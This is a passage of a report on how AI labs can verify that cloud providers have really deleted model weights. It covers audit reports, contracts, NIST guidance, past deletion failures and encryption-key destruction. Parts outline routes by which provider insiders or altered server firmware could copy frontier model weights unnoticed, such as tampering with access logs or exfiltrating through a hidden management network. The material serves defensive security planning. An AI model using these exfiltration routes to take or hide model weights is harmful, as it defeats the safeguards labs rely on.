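### What the lab's own records show

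Cloud providers can log each delete command, with the name of the file, the account that sent the command and the time. The lab may first have to turn on logging for individual files, and it should keep the log outside the project or account it plans to delete. The log entry would help in a dispute because it shows when the lab sent the command, but it doesn't show that the provider erased anything.

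The lab can also request the file and check that it gets an error. The error doesn't show that the data has left the disks. With Google, the file may only be soft-deleted, so an engineer should also check the bucket's soft-deleted files.

The storage bill is a more independent check. Google charges for soft-deleted data, so the bill should fall only when the soft-delete period ends. But at $0.02 per gigabyte, a 14 TB checkpoint costs $280 a month, too little to notice in the accounts of a lab that spends billions on computing. Comparing the amount of data billed for each bucket before and after is more useful. If a bucket shrinks by 12 TB when the lab has deleted 14 TB, about 2 TB is still there, which is enough to hold the entire model in its compact form. The remaining data may be an older version that the clean-up script missed.

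The lab's cloud bill covers only what the lab stores. It doesn't list the snapshots the provider makes for its own disaster recovery, so the charge for a checkpoint can drop to zero while backups still contain it.

If the provider offers a log of its own staff's access to customers' files, the lab can check whether any of them opened the checkpoint before the deletion. After the deletion, an empty log is weak evidence that no copy remains, because a copy may exist that nobody has touched yet, or someone may have reached the disk in a way that the log doesn't record.

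The table shows how far each signal goes for a checkpoint in a Google bucket with default settings.

| What the lab can check | Last stage it can confirm | What may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the delete command | The request, on day 0 | Everything |
| Missing file in the normal listing | The start of soft deletion, on day 0 | A copy that users can restore, plus backups |
| Missing file in the soft-deleted listing | The end of soft deletion, on day 7 | Data in active storage and backups |
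| Amount of data on the bill | The end of soft deletion, on day 7 | Data in active storage and backups |
| Log of access by provider staff | None | Any copy that nobody has opened through a logged tool |

None of these signals shows when the keys are destroyed, when logical deletion ends or when the last backup expires. If Google's software failed to remove a checkpoint from active storage, the lab's records would look the same as after a successful deletion.

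The lab can see more on a rented machine that it still controls. Its engineers can overwrite an internal drive, read it back and confirm that the old data is gone from every part they can reach.

### Asking the provider for a receipt

Neither the main clauses of Google's addendum nor Amazon's sovereign-cloud DPA requires the provider to tell a customer when it has finished deleting a file. The only confirmation Google describes comes on day 0, when it marks the data as deleted.

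A lab might be able to get written confirmation that its last backup has expired by requesting it as an extra instruction, which both contracts allow, but neither company has to agree. Written instructions to Google Cloud count only if Google acknowledges them as instructions under the addendum. AWS requires a prior written agreement for anything outside the standard instructions, including agreement on any extra fees. If AWS declines, the customer can terminate the contract.

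A useful deletion receipt would identify the file and its version, and give the dates when the provider destroyed the keys and when the last backup containing the file expired. The lab would still have to trust the provider. But if the receipt were false, the lab would have a much clearer claim against the provider than if it had only a general web page about how deletion usually works.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors test

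In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a provider's security controls exist and work. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often a year, so it is more useful to a lab.

Every SOC 2 audit covers security criteria, which include making the data on old equipment unreadable before the company stops protecting that equipment. The confidentiality criteria, which include disposing of confidential information, are optional, so a report that omits them might cover shredded drives but contain little about deleted files.

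ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. The controls in its 2022 edition include deleting information and securely disposing of equipment. A certificate shows that an auditor found that the company's management system met the standard, but it's short and doesn't normally describe individual tests.

In its addendum, Google Cloud promises to maintain an ISO 27001 certificate and to update its SOC 2 report every year. It also promises a SOC 3 report, a shorter public version of the SOC 2 report that leaves out the detailed tests. These promises cover only the services on a list that Google publishes. Google can't remove a service from the list unless it has discontinued that service, but a new storage product might not be listed yet, so a lab should check before copying weights to it.

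In the addendum, Google says the purpose of these reports is to verify its "Security Measures", which include erasing retired disks. The 180-day deadline for deleting customers' data is in a separate part of the contract, but Google also offers the reports as evidence that it complies with the whole addendum, including that deadline. An auditor may well have tested the deadline, but the contract doesn't promise such a test, so the lab has to look for it in the report.

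On its page about data center security, AWS says that outside auditors check more than 2,600 requirements throughout the year. Depending on the audit program, they may interview employees about how they handle and dispose of storage devices, watch camera feeds, and observe entrances and hallways. They often examine the cameras and electronic door controls too. These are sensible ways to find out whether someone could carry a drive out of the building, but they wouldn't show whether Amazon's software had cleared a shard of a deleted checkpoint from a drive still in use.

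Auditors also can't check everything, so they often test a sample. Suppose that staff failed to wipe 1% of retired drives in a given year, and an auditor picked 25 drives at random from the records. The chance that all 25 were properly wiped is

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

so the auditor would find nothing wrong about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad drive, the auditor would need to check 299 of them.

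When software does the deleting, an auditor may test one deletion and then confirm that engineers can't change the software without approval. This approach is reasonable if the software treats all files alike, because a fault that affects every file will show up in the one tested. It's less likely to catch a fault that affects only unusual files, such as a 14 TB checkpoint.

An auditor's report can also cover a period that ends before a deletion is complete. Suppose the report covers calendar year 2027 and a lab deletes a checkpoint on 1 October. Google's 180 days would run until 29 March 2028 at the earliest, so that report couldn't cover the expiry of the last backups. The lab would have to wait for the report on 2028, which would probably come out in 2029.

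A clean report still makes it much less likely that a provider has no deletion process, or has one that its staff routinely ignore. A lab that reads the full SOC 2 report can also see which tests the auditor ran and where a control failed. But unless the auditor picked the lab's checkpoint, the report includes no check of that file.

### What the NIST guideline says about disks and clouds

Providers often cite NIST 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, when they explain how they dispose of disks. Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) came out on 26 September 2025 and replaced the December 2014 edition. It is written for US federal agencies, but other organizations can use it voluntarily.

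The guideline has three methods of sanitization, which the July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines as follows:

- *Clear* removes data from all the storage that a user can address, typically by overwriting it. This protects against simple attempts to recover data through the device's normal interface.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but leaves the device potentially reusable. Cryptographic erasure belongs here.
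- *Destroy* makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

The draft warns against shredding or pulverizing storage devices except for the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small area. Under Google's published process, staff crush or shred drives they can't erase. The danger for a checkpoint seems small, since each fragment would hold at most a tiny, encrypted part of the model.

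NIST's notice announcing the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* lists the changes from Revision 1. The older edition gave advice on sanitizing particular devices, while the new one mostly covers how an organization should run a sanitization program. For nearly all techniques, it refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitizing storage), National Security Agency specifications, or another standard the organization has approved. The exception is cryptographic erasure, which now has a fuller section on how to destroy keys and when an organization can rely on keys it manages outside the storage device.

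This makes a provider's statement that it follows NIST 800-88 less informative, because under Revision 2 a provider could follow the guideline by using a standard it approved itself. A lab should therefore ask which revision the provider means and which technique it uses on each kind of drive.

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in the draft that cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for cloud storage, where the customer has no physical access to the disk. Destruction doesn't apply to virtual storage. They advise organizations to understand this before putting sensitive data in the cloud.

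The draft also discusses a drive that holds data from several customers, one of whom leaves. Wiping the whole drive would be safest, but it would destroy the other customers' data, so the provider may sanitize only part of it. Some of the departing customer's data may have spilled into other areas, however. For instance, when a drive replaces a failing block with a spare, the old block can keep its contents, and ordinary write commands may never reach it. If the drive or the storage system uses separate keys for separate pieces of data, destroying the right keys solves most of this problem. That supports Google's use of a different key for each chunk of a file, provided Google destroys every copy of each key.

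More specific advice may come from IEEE 2883.2, a standard for sanitizing cloud and virtual storage. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a set of slides from the storage industry association SNIA, lists the standard as still in development.

The draft distinguishes *verification*, which means checking that the sanitization technique ran to completion, from *validation*, which means checking that the data is actually gone. A status message from the erasing tool can be enough for verification. In the draft's example, a shredder works properly but produces pieces 50% larger than the organization allows, so the shredding passes verification but fails validation.

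A lab that overwrites the drives in its rented machines could run into the same problem. The draft describes a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. The drive may have stored the user's data anywhere in the 1,024 GB. If an engineer overwrites the 900 GB and reads it back, every block will look clean, but up to 124 GB of old data may remain in the rest of the drive.

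Under NIST's draft guideline, organizations don't need to sample a drive's contents after clearing or purging it, unless their own rules require it. A provider can therefore follow the guideline without anyone checking the drive for leftover data.

NIST's Guidelines for Media Sanitization (SP 800-88) recommends a certificate for each device, which is the closest thing to a receipt in any of the documents reviewed here. The certificate lists the device's serial number, the sanitization method and tool, how staff verified the result, and the name and signature of the person responsible. Providers can skip it for large numbers of devices that hold data of very low confidentiality.

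Such a certificate would be hard for a lab to use because it covers a disk, while the lab deleted a file. To connect the two, the provider would need a record of every disk that had ever held a piece of the checkpoint, including disks its software had since moved the data off. Chandramouli and Hibbard make a related point about their own certificates. If an organization loses track of some devices, its certificates show only that it sanitized the ones it found.

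### Whether the lab can send its own auditor

A lab that isn't satisfied with the provider's reports may want to inspect the deletion for itself. Google Cloud lets a customer or its independent auditor conduct audits, including inspections, only "if required under Applicable Privacy Law", which its addendum defines as the privacy, data security and data protection laws that apply to the customer's personal data. Otherwise, the customer can audit Google only by reading its certificates and SOC reports.

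Under this clause, the lab has a right to an inspection only if the weights or something else it stores with Google contains personal data. To claim that right on the basis of the weights, it would have to argue that its model contains personal data, as it would under the GDPR's deletion duty, and it has good reason to deny this elsewhere.

A lab may be able to get around this if privacy law gives it an audit right because it stores chat logs or other personal data with Google. Under the clause, the audit is meant to verify Google's compliance with "its obligations under this Addendum", which include deleting all customer data, weights among them. Google could reply that it has to allow only as much auditing as privacy law requires, and privacy law doesn't require anyone to check on weights. Google and the lab also have to agree on the scope in advance, so Google would have a good opportunity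 to exclude the weights.

Google can charge for the audit, based on its reasonable costs, and the lab also pays its own auditor. Google can object to an auditor who is unqualified, not independent, a competitor or otherwise clearly unsuitable. The lab then has to appoint someone else or do the audit itself. Letting the lab do the audit is odd when the lab competes with Google, as Anthropic does, because under a literal reading Google could reject a consultant who works for a competitor but not the competitor's own staff.

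In an earlier edition of the addendum, Google Cloud gave the main audit right only where European data protection law applied, while the current text applies it wherever a privacy law requires an audit. But in the earlier edition, Google promised to make available "all information necessary to demonstrate such compliance", whereas in the current main clauses it promises to "reasonably cooperate". European customers may get more under the addendum's appendix on specific privacy laws.

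Customers also agree in the addendum that Google's security measures are appropriate to the risk to their data. A lab that later complained that Google's deletion checks were too weak for a dangerous model would have to explain why it had agreed to this.

AWS's arrangement gives the customer less. Under its sovereign-cloud DPA, a customer exercises its right to an audit "by instructing AWS to carry out the audit" that AWS already commissions at least once a year. AWS selects and pays the auditor. The report is AWS's confidential information, and the customer can see it only after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

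A customer can ask Amazon in writing for a different kind of audit, such as an inspection by its own expert. If Amazon refuses, the customer's remedy is to terminate the agreement. A small company could credibly threaten to do this, since it can move its files elsewhere. A lab committed to billions of dollars in minimum payments would find it very hard to leave over an audit, and if it did leave, it still wouldn't know whether the old copies were gone.

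Amazon's DPA applies only to personal data that the customer uploads, so it probably gives a lab no right to audit how Amazon handles weights. The lab could still ask for Amazon's SOC 2 report, as other customers do.

A large lab can try to negotiate better terms, such as a right to see particular records: the log of the deletion job for a named file, the record of the key's destruction, and the expiry date of the last snapshot. The lab would learn more from these than from a right to inspect Google's or Amazon's data centers, which would be expensive to use and might reveal little, since an inspector can't identify one customer's data by looking at the servers. Providers might also accept a right to see records more readily, because they could produce them without exposing other customers' data or letting a competitor's staff into the building.

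### Whether labs trust their providers' staff

Even with those records, a lab has to trust the people who produce them. In late 2025, a public dispute arose over how far Anthropic trusts them. It concerned the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

At the time, the policy required strong protection of certain models' weights against most attackers, a level Anthropic called the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard required protection against "corporate espionage teams", but a May 2025 change had excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

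In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was in breach of those commitments. He inferred from Claude's wide availability that its weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he reasoned, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. They could alter the access logs, or quietly direct a new copy of the model to a different machine, and then read the weights out of its memory.

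He also doubted that Anthropic could detect this, because he thought it unlikely that the company had its own cameras in these data centers or tamper-proof records of who entered them. Even if it did, he wrote, it could do little to confirm that the provider was telling the truth about where the machines and cameras were. A lab trying to confirm a deletion has the same problem, because the provider controls the evidence.

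Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat was outside the policy's scope because people with authorized access at a provider counted as insiders. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. His main concern at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

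Habryka answered that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the exception would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on Karnofsky's reading, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. But the policy referred to people with access to the *systems*, a much larger group. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights and didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

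That concession helps Habryka, because if only people with authorized access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders, then Anthropic had promised to protect against theft organized by a data center manager who can walk up to the machine but isn't allowed to see the weights. Karnofsky's remaining argument was practical. He guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he wasn't personally confident of that.

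Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording, but neither side offered much evidence about the actual danger. His personal guess was a chance of about 50% that one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice of providers especially reckless. His complaint was mostly that the policy's wording should match what Anthropic meant by it.

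The dispute was about models in use, whose weights have to be readable in a machine's memory. A deleted checkpoint is normally encrypted and split across many disks, so recovering the weights would be harder for a thief at the provider, and impossible once the keys were gone. But a lab would have some chance of noticing an attack on the machines that run its models, because it monitors them, and it can't monitor an old backup in the same way.

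Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten it, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the new version the most significant update so far. The 2025 text may therefore no longer reflect what Anthropic promises about its providers' staff.

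## Cases in which cloud deletion failed or went wrong

Customers, journalists and outside researchers revealed most of the known failures of cloud deletion. None of the cases is known to involve model weights, and several are more than ten years old. The providers say they have fixed the technical faults they admitted to. But the cases show how deletion fails in practice, and some of the same failures could leave a whole checkpoint undeleted.

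### Apple's warning to Amazon

In 2024, Business Insider reported that Apple had alerted AWS to a security issue, and that AWS had then made significant changes to its data-deletion process (Sharma, 2024, *How and why Apple's alert made Amazon change its AWS's data-deletion process*).

The story rests on an internal document, which is weaker evidence than a public admission or a test that others can repeat. If the story is accurate, Amazon's own checks probably missed a weakness in its deletion process until a large customer complained. Amazon doesn't publish a deadline for deleting a closed account's contents, so a customer would struggle to tell a failed deletion from a slow one.

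An issue with a deletion process could mean that anything from a few stray records to complete files was left behind, so the report alone doesn't establish that a checkpoint would have survived. It does suggest that a customer as large as Apple can get a provider to change how it deletes data. A small lab with the same complaint might have found that much harder.

### The account that Amazon said it had terminated

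Abdelkader Boudih, an open-source developer who writes as Seuros, had used AWS for ten years when Amazon asked him to verify his account in July 2025. Another company had been paying his bills of about $200 a month, and its owner had disappeared. Amazon rejected Boudih's documents as unreadable on 22 July and closed the account the next day, according to *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (Seuros, 2025).

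On 24 July, Boudih asked Amazon whether his data still existed. Support staff sent several replies that didn't answer the question. On 29 July, they told him that because he hadn't completed the verification in time, "the resources on the account were terminated".

Boudih published the story a few days later. Tarus Balog, an AWS employee who read it, contacted him on 4 August and escalated the case inside the company. Amazon had restored the account by the morning of 6 August.

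Seuros reports in *AWS Restored My Account* that his virtual machines had been "stopped", which on AWS means that the customer can restart them, whereas a "terminated" machine is permanently gone. They came back online when he started them. Amazon had terminated his database but still had a snapshot from 19 July. He got most of his data back but lost the last few weeks of work.

He treats the 19 July snapshot as proof that Amazon was still backing up the database four days after it claimed to have terminated everything. This holds only if the support message referred to 15 July, the original verification deadline. If Amazon terminated the database when it closed the account on 23 July, the snapshot is unsurprising. The restoration is stronger evidence because it came eight days after Amazon told him in writing that his resources were terminated.

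Balog attributed the delay to how Amazon had handled the accounts. When the other company took over the bills, Amazon linked that company's resources with Boudih's, and staff could only separate them by restoring everything. Amazon apparently still had the resources of a second customer that had stopped paying, and restored those as well.

An unnamed person who claimed to work at AWS told Boudih a different version, in which a team had been running a test on little-used accounts. A developer supposedly typed an option with two dashes instead of one, so the tool ignored the option and deleted the accounts when it was only meant to simulate deleting them. Boudih says he can't prove this, and the Tom's Hardware article *AWS user's data returned* notes that nobody ever verified the person's identity.

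Amazon denies that an accident was to blame. According to *AWS Data Crisis* (Hunt, 2025), a spokesperson said the company warned Boudih, then suspended the account under its standard security procedures because he failed the verification. But Tom's Hardware points out that Amazon explained only the suspension, not the termination that seemed to follow it.

Amazon keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days, and it restored Boudih's account after 14. It may have treated his suspended account the same way, while support staff wrongly believed, or carelessly wrote, that the data was gone. This is the simplest explanation, and it doesn't rely on the unnamed insider. Boudih suggests that Amazon might keep deeper backups for its own protection, but he calls this only a theory.

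Most of the correspondence is public only because Boudih quoted it, but Balog's later behavior supports Boudih's version of events. *AWS Fired the One Employee Who Gave a Damn*, by Seuros, reports that when Balog left AWS in 2026, he named restoring this AWS account as his proudest accomplishment there.

The case is a bad sign for a lab that wants written confirmation of deletion. If a lab had left a checkpoint on the disks of those stopped machines, the whole checkpoint would have survived, whatever its size, even though an email from Amazon seemed to confirm its destruction. Other customers couldn't have read it, but Amazon's staff could evidently have restored it. A general statement from a support desk therefore can't replace a detailed deletion receipt.

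### Google's deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

In May 2024, Google deleted a large part of a computing environment that its customer UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, wanted to keep. The fund had about 615,000 members and $124 billion under management, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). UniSuper used what Google calls a private cloud, a set of virtual machines, storage and networks that Google runs for a single customer.

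Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of one of UniSuper's private clouds to a blank parameter. Google's staff left it blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year, and Google's software automatically deleted the private cloud when the year ended.

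Google says its services have strong safeguards against this, including soft deletion, advance warnings and human checks, "as appropriate". UniSuper got no warning because Google's software sent one only when a customer had requested the deletion. Google doesn't say whether soft deletion applied to UniSuper's private cloud. Presumably nobody could simply reverse the deletion, since UniSuper and Google worked around the clock for several days to recover it.

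UniSuper's online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The wrong setting that led to the deletion had been in place for about a year before that, apparently without UniSuper or Google noticing.

UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two places to protect against an outage, but both copies belonged to the same private cloud, and Google's software deleted them together. UniSuper calls the two places "two geographies", while Google refers to two zones in one region.

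UniSuper's backups outside the private cloud survived. Some were with another provider, and others were in Google Cloud Storage, in the same region as the deleted systems. Google said that the Cloud Storage backups were unaffected and helped with the recovery. The Pragmatic Engineer's earlier claim, made shortly after the incident, that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without an outside backup therefore looks too strong.

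Google has since withdrawn the internal tool, corrected the automatic deletion and manually reviewed its other customers' private clouds. It says nothing similar had happened before.

This kind of fault wouldn't expose a checkpoint to a thief, but it could destroy the only copy of a model a lab needed. A large deletion can also miss a lot of data. If a lab shut down its whole training environment in the same way, it would still have every checkpoint it had copied to object storage, including copies in the same region.

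UniSuper lost access to a private cloud and had to rebuild it, but Google's account doesn't cover what remained on the disks. The encrypted data may have stayed there for weeks, as Google's published process allows, so the case also doesn't show that Google can erase data quickly.

The Pragmatic Engineer added when republishing the article that Google caused another outage in May 2026 by blocking the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Google didn't delete the account. But a block would be a problem for a lab that urgently needed to destroy a model, because Google would still have the weights and the lab couldn't log in to delete them.

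### Data left for the next customer

In 2011, the London security company Context Information Security began testing virtual servers rented from Amazon, Gigenet, Rackspace and VPS.NET for data left by earlier customers. It found such data on the disks of some Rackspace and VPS.NET servers, according to Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws*.

In a blog post quoted in Information Age, the researchers said they found personal information and parts of customer databases. They also found system information that an attacker could have combined with other data to take over other customers' servers, according to Firstpost's *'Dirty Disks' Raise Questions About Cloud Security* (2017).

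The fault came from how the providers prepared new servers. They wrote the operating system to the start of the disk and left the rest unchanged, so anything an earlier customer had stored there remained until the new customer wrote over it. Rackspace wiped disks when customers gave them up, but the wiping didn't always work.

Context gave the companies six months to fix their problems and then another six when the fixes weren't ready. It published the full details in April 2012. Rackspace had to change its wiping procedure and also deal with fragments of other customers' data that might already be on its servers. It moved its Linux customers to different software for running virtual machines and cleaned up the fragments. Context tested the new system and confirmed the fix worked. Rackspace said it knew of no case in which anyone had viewed or exploited customers' data.

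VPS.NET also said it had solved the problem. Its service used OnApp's software, as did more than 250 other providers. Silicon UK's *"Dirty Disk" Vulnerability Threatens The Cloud* warned that shared storage in those providers' clouds could leak data too. OnApp added a wiping feature but made it optional.

Carlos Rego of OnApp defended this choice to Computer Weekly, saying that wiping whole areas of disk put heavy stress on systems, that some cheap providers might be unable to afford it, and that it was debatable how useful the leftover data would be. His point about cost was fair, but the provider pays for the wiping while the earlier customer bears most of the risk, so a provider that competes on price has a reason to leave the feature off.

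DigitalOcean, an American provider that grew quickly by selling cheap servers, had this problem twice in one year. In April 2013, a Wired reporter asked the company about new servers that contained a previous customer's data. DigitalOcean said in *Resolved LVM data issue* (2013) that it had known about the problem and had securely erased data before it introduced a new range of servers. It estimated that less than 3% of its virtual servers were at risk. It changed its software so that every new server would start with a blank disk, which it said eliminated the issue "entirely".

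By December the problem had returned because DigitalOcean no longer wiped deleted servers by default. Wiping every one had slowed down its systems, and some deletions took a very long time, so the company made wiping optional. Customers who deleted servers through the website could see a checkbox for it, but DigitalOcean never told those who used its programming interface that the default had changed.

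*Scrubbing Data a Concern in the Digital Ocean Cloud* (Kerner, 2014) reports that the developer Jeffrey Paul raised the problem in a public post on GitHub. DigitalOcean first responded defensively, saying in *Transparency regarding data security* that no data had "leaked" between accounts, because the data was recoverable only if a user hadn't wiped it, and such data "should be considered not sensitive". Customers objected, and two days later the company added a section headed "We Messed Up!"

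DigitalOcean made wiping the default for all deletions again. It also changed how it set up disks, so that any part a new customer hadn't yet written to would look empty even if the wiping had failed. This second change stops the new customer from reading the previous customer's data but doesn't erase it, so staff with direct access to the disks might still be able to read it. Moisey Uretsky of DigitalOcean told Kerner that the company would now bear the cost of wiping.

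DigitalOcean fixed the bug but undid the fix within nine months because it slowed the service, and this reversal matters more than the original bug. An auditor who tested a few deletions in May 2013 might have found nothing wrong. Fast-growing AI clouds that want to reuse their machines quickly face the same temptation, and wiping terabytes of drives takes much longer than wiping the small disks DigitalOcean rented out.

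These faults would probably not have exposed a large model, mainly because the disks were small. DigitalOcean's cheapest server had a 20 GB drive. A 2 TB set of weights would fill 100 of those drives, and a 14 TB checkpoint would fill 700. A thief would have had to rent the right disks before other customers overwrote them, recognize the model's pieces among many strangers' files, and put them back in order.

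The risk is greater for a lab that rents modern machines with large internal drives, since a 2 TB model fits on one drive. If a GPU cloud failed to wipe that drive and the lab hadn't encrypted it, the next customer might find every shard of the model on it. Machines like Amazon's, which destroy the drive's encryption key when the lab gives up the machine, would prevent this even if nobody wiped the drive.

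### Altered firmware on rented machines

In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that a provider's deletion process could miss part of a machine. It rented a whole server from SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud, to test whether a change to the firmware would remain when the server passed to the next customer.

This firmware runs the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server. Providers use the controller to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, so it has more control over the server than the customer's operating system does.

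Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes the test, in which researchers harmlessly changed a single bit of a comment in the controller's firmware and gave the controller an extra administrator account. They returned the server to IBM, then rented more servers under a different user account until they got the same one back, which they recognized by its serial number.

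IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account, but it didn't include the firmware, so the altered bit was still there. The controller's logs had also survived, and its main administrator password hadn't changed. A new customer could have learned something about the previous one from the logs, and anyone who knew the password could have taken control of the machine more easily later.

Eclypsium didn't report finding any earlier customer's files. It tested one type of server at one provider, and it chose a data center with few servers of that type to make it easier to get the same server again. An attacker targeting a particular lab would find this much harder in a large data center. Eclypsium argued that the problem wasn't limited to IBM, but it didn't test other providers. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) points out that Eclypsium also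 sells firmware security products.

Eclypsium first wrote to IBM in September 2018, and IBM published its response the day before Eclypsium went public in February 2019. IBM said it now reinstalled the factory firmware on every controller before giving the machine to another customer, erased the logs and created new passwords. It also said it had found no sign that anyone had misused the flaw. Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorized access to IBM's machines on the morning of 26 February, so the fix may not have reached every machine by then.

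IBM and Eclypsium also disagreed about the flaw's severity, which IBM rated as low and Eclypsium rated 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium has the better argument about the possible damage, because the controller can read the server's files and memory and send data out over the network. But Eclypsium didn't steal any data in its test, and an attacker would still have needed to write firmware that could.

Deletion does not protect against malicious firmware left by a previous customer. If the firmware copied the weights while the lab was using them, the thief would still have a copy after the provider had erased all of its own.

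The size of a frontier model gives some protection here too. The trillion-parameter model needs about four machines with eight chips each, so one altered machine would normally hold only part of it. An attacker could get around this by altering several machines or by using the first to steal the passwords for the lab's shared storage. At one gigabit per second, sending out the 2 TB of weights would take about four and a half hours. A lab that monitors its network traffic might notice the transfer, but the controller can have its own network connection, which the lab may not be able to see.

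Eclypsium advises customers to check the firmware of newly rented machines, reinstall it if they can, and watch for changes afterwards. The firmware check is one of the few a lab can make before putting weights on a machine, but the provider must give the lab enough access.

None of these tests covered GPU memory. A provider's ability to clear a disk or a management controller is weak evidence that it also clears GPU memory.

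### Why the cases give no failure rate

A lab can't use a handful of public cases to estimate how often deletion fails. It would need to know how many deletions providers carried out and how many went wrong, and none of these cases includes either number. DigitalOcean's 3% was the share of its servers that it thought were at risk.

Context's test comes closest, since it examined four providers and found the fault at two. But with a sample of four, even one picked at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of providers with the fault would run from about 7% to 93%. That share would also describe providers in 2011, and a provider with the fault might still have deleted most of its customers' data correctly.

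The public cases are also the ones that somebody could notice. Context could read the old data because it wasn't encrypted, Boudih learned his data still existed because Amazon gave it back, and UniSuper's systems stopped working. A checkpoint that stayed in a provider's backups for a year too long would produce none of these signs.

Encryption makes a missed deletion much less dangerous, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding one by renting a server and reading the disk. So a provider with no public incidents may delete everything on time, or it may fail in ways that only its own staff could discover.

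## Destroying the encryption key, and whether deletion can be proved

Destroying one encryption key can make every copy of a checkpoint unreadable, including copies in backups that haven't expired. On Google Cloud, a lab that sets up its keys in advance can cut the 180-day wait to about 46 days, or to almost nothing if the lab, rather than Google, holds the key. But the lab can't prove that the provider has no other copy of the key or the weights.

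### How envelope encryption works

Cloud providers encrypt stored files with two layers of keys, a method called *envelope encryption*. *Data keys* encrypt the file, and a *master key* encrypts the data keys. Google Cloud describes the steps:

1. The storage system splits the file into chunks and generates a random data key for each chunk.
2. It encrypts each chunk with that chunk's data key.
3. It sends the data keys to a separate key service, which encrypts them with the master key and sends them back.
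4. It stores each encrypted data key near its chunk.

The provider therefore keeps two things for each chunk, where E(k, x) means x encrypted with key k:

E(data key, chunk) and E(master key, data key)

To read the checkpoint, the storage system sends the encrypted data keys to the key service for decryption. If the master key no longer exists, decryption fails and the chunks stay unreadable. A master key is typically 256 bits long, so an attacker guessing it would face 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possibilities.

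Destroying the master key also makes backups unreadable. A snapshot may contain the encrypted chunks and the encrypted data keys, but neither can be decrypted without the master key. Google's chunks can be up to several gigabytes each, so a 14 TB checkpoint has at least a few thousand data keys, and destroying a 32-byte master key makes all of them unusable.

### Who can destroy the master key

By default, the provider owns the master key and the lab can't destroy it. Google typically uses the same master keys for many customers, so destroying one to delete a lab's checkpoint would also make other customers' files unreadable. Google backs these keys up and describes them as "indefinitely recoverable".

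Under the default arrangement, Google can destroy only the checkpoint's data keys. If an old snapshot contains copies of them, Google could still decrypt those copies with the master key. Google also encrypts most backup files separately, using a stored key and a random seed for each file, but it doesn't say that it destroys the seed when a customer deletes data.

AWS says it doesn't let customers delete the keys it owns or manages for them. Sato warns in *Cryptographic Erasure*, a guide for AWS users, that S3 uses such keys by default. On Azure, Microsoft also manages the keys for stored data by default. A lab that never changed its encryption settings therefore can't delete its weights by destroying the key at any of the three providers.

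The alternative is a *customer-managed key*. The lab creates its own master key in the provider's key service, and no other customer's data depends on it. The lab decides who can use the key and when to destroy it, but the key is still on the provider's machines. Google Cloud says in *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, last updated in April 2026, that no employee can access customers' unencrypted keys.

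A lab can also keep the master key outside the provider's cloud, in its own hardware or a specialist company's. Google Cloud explains that the lab creates the key in the outside system, gives its Google project permission to use it, and registers the key's address. Google then has to send data keys to that system to have them decrypted.

Amazon's version adds a second layer of encryption. AWS's *External key stores* explains that Amazon first encrypts with its own key, then sends the result to the customer's hardware to be encrypted again. Neither side can decrypt the data alone, so destroying either key makes the data unreadable.

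Microsoft has only recently added external keys to Azure. They are in public preview in all public regions, but customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for access (*External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*).

Finally, the lab can encrypt a checkpoint before uploading it and never give the provider the key. This suits archived checkpoints, but the lab has to decrypt them before it can resume training from them.

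| Where the master key is | Can the lab destroy it? | Main drawback for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's default system | No | The lab depends on the provider's own deletion process |
| Provider's key service, as a customer-managed key | Yes, usually after a wait | The provider may keep backups of the key |
| Outside the provider's cloud | Yes, at once | If the key system fails, the lab can't read its files |
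| With the lab, which encrypts before uploading | Yes, at once | The provider's machines can't use the file until the lab decrypts it |

If the lab keeps the key on a device in its own building, it can erase and destroy the device and check the result. It still has to find its backups of the key, but it can inspect those itself.

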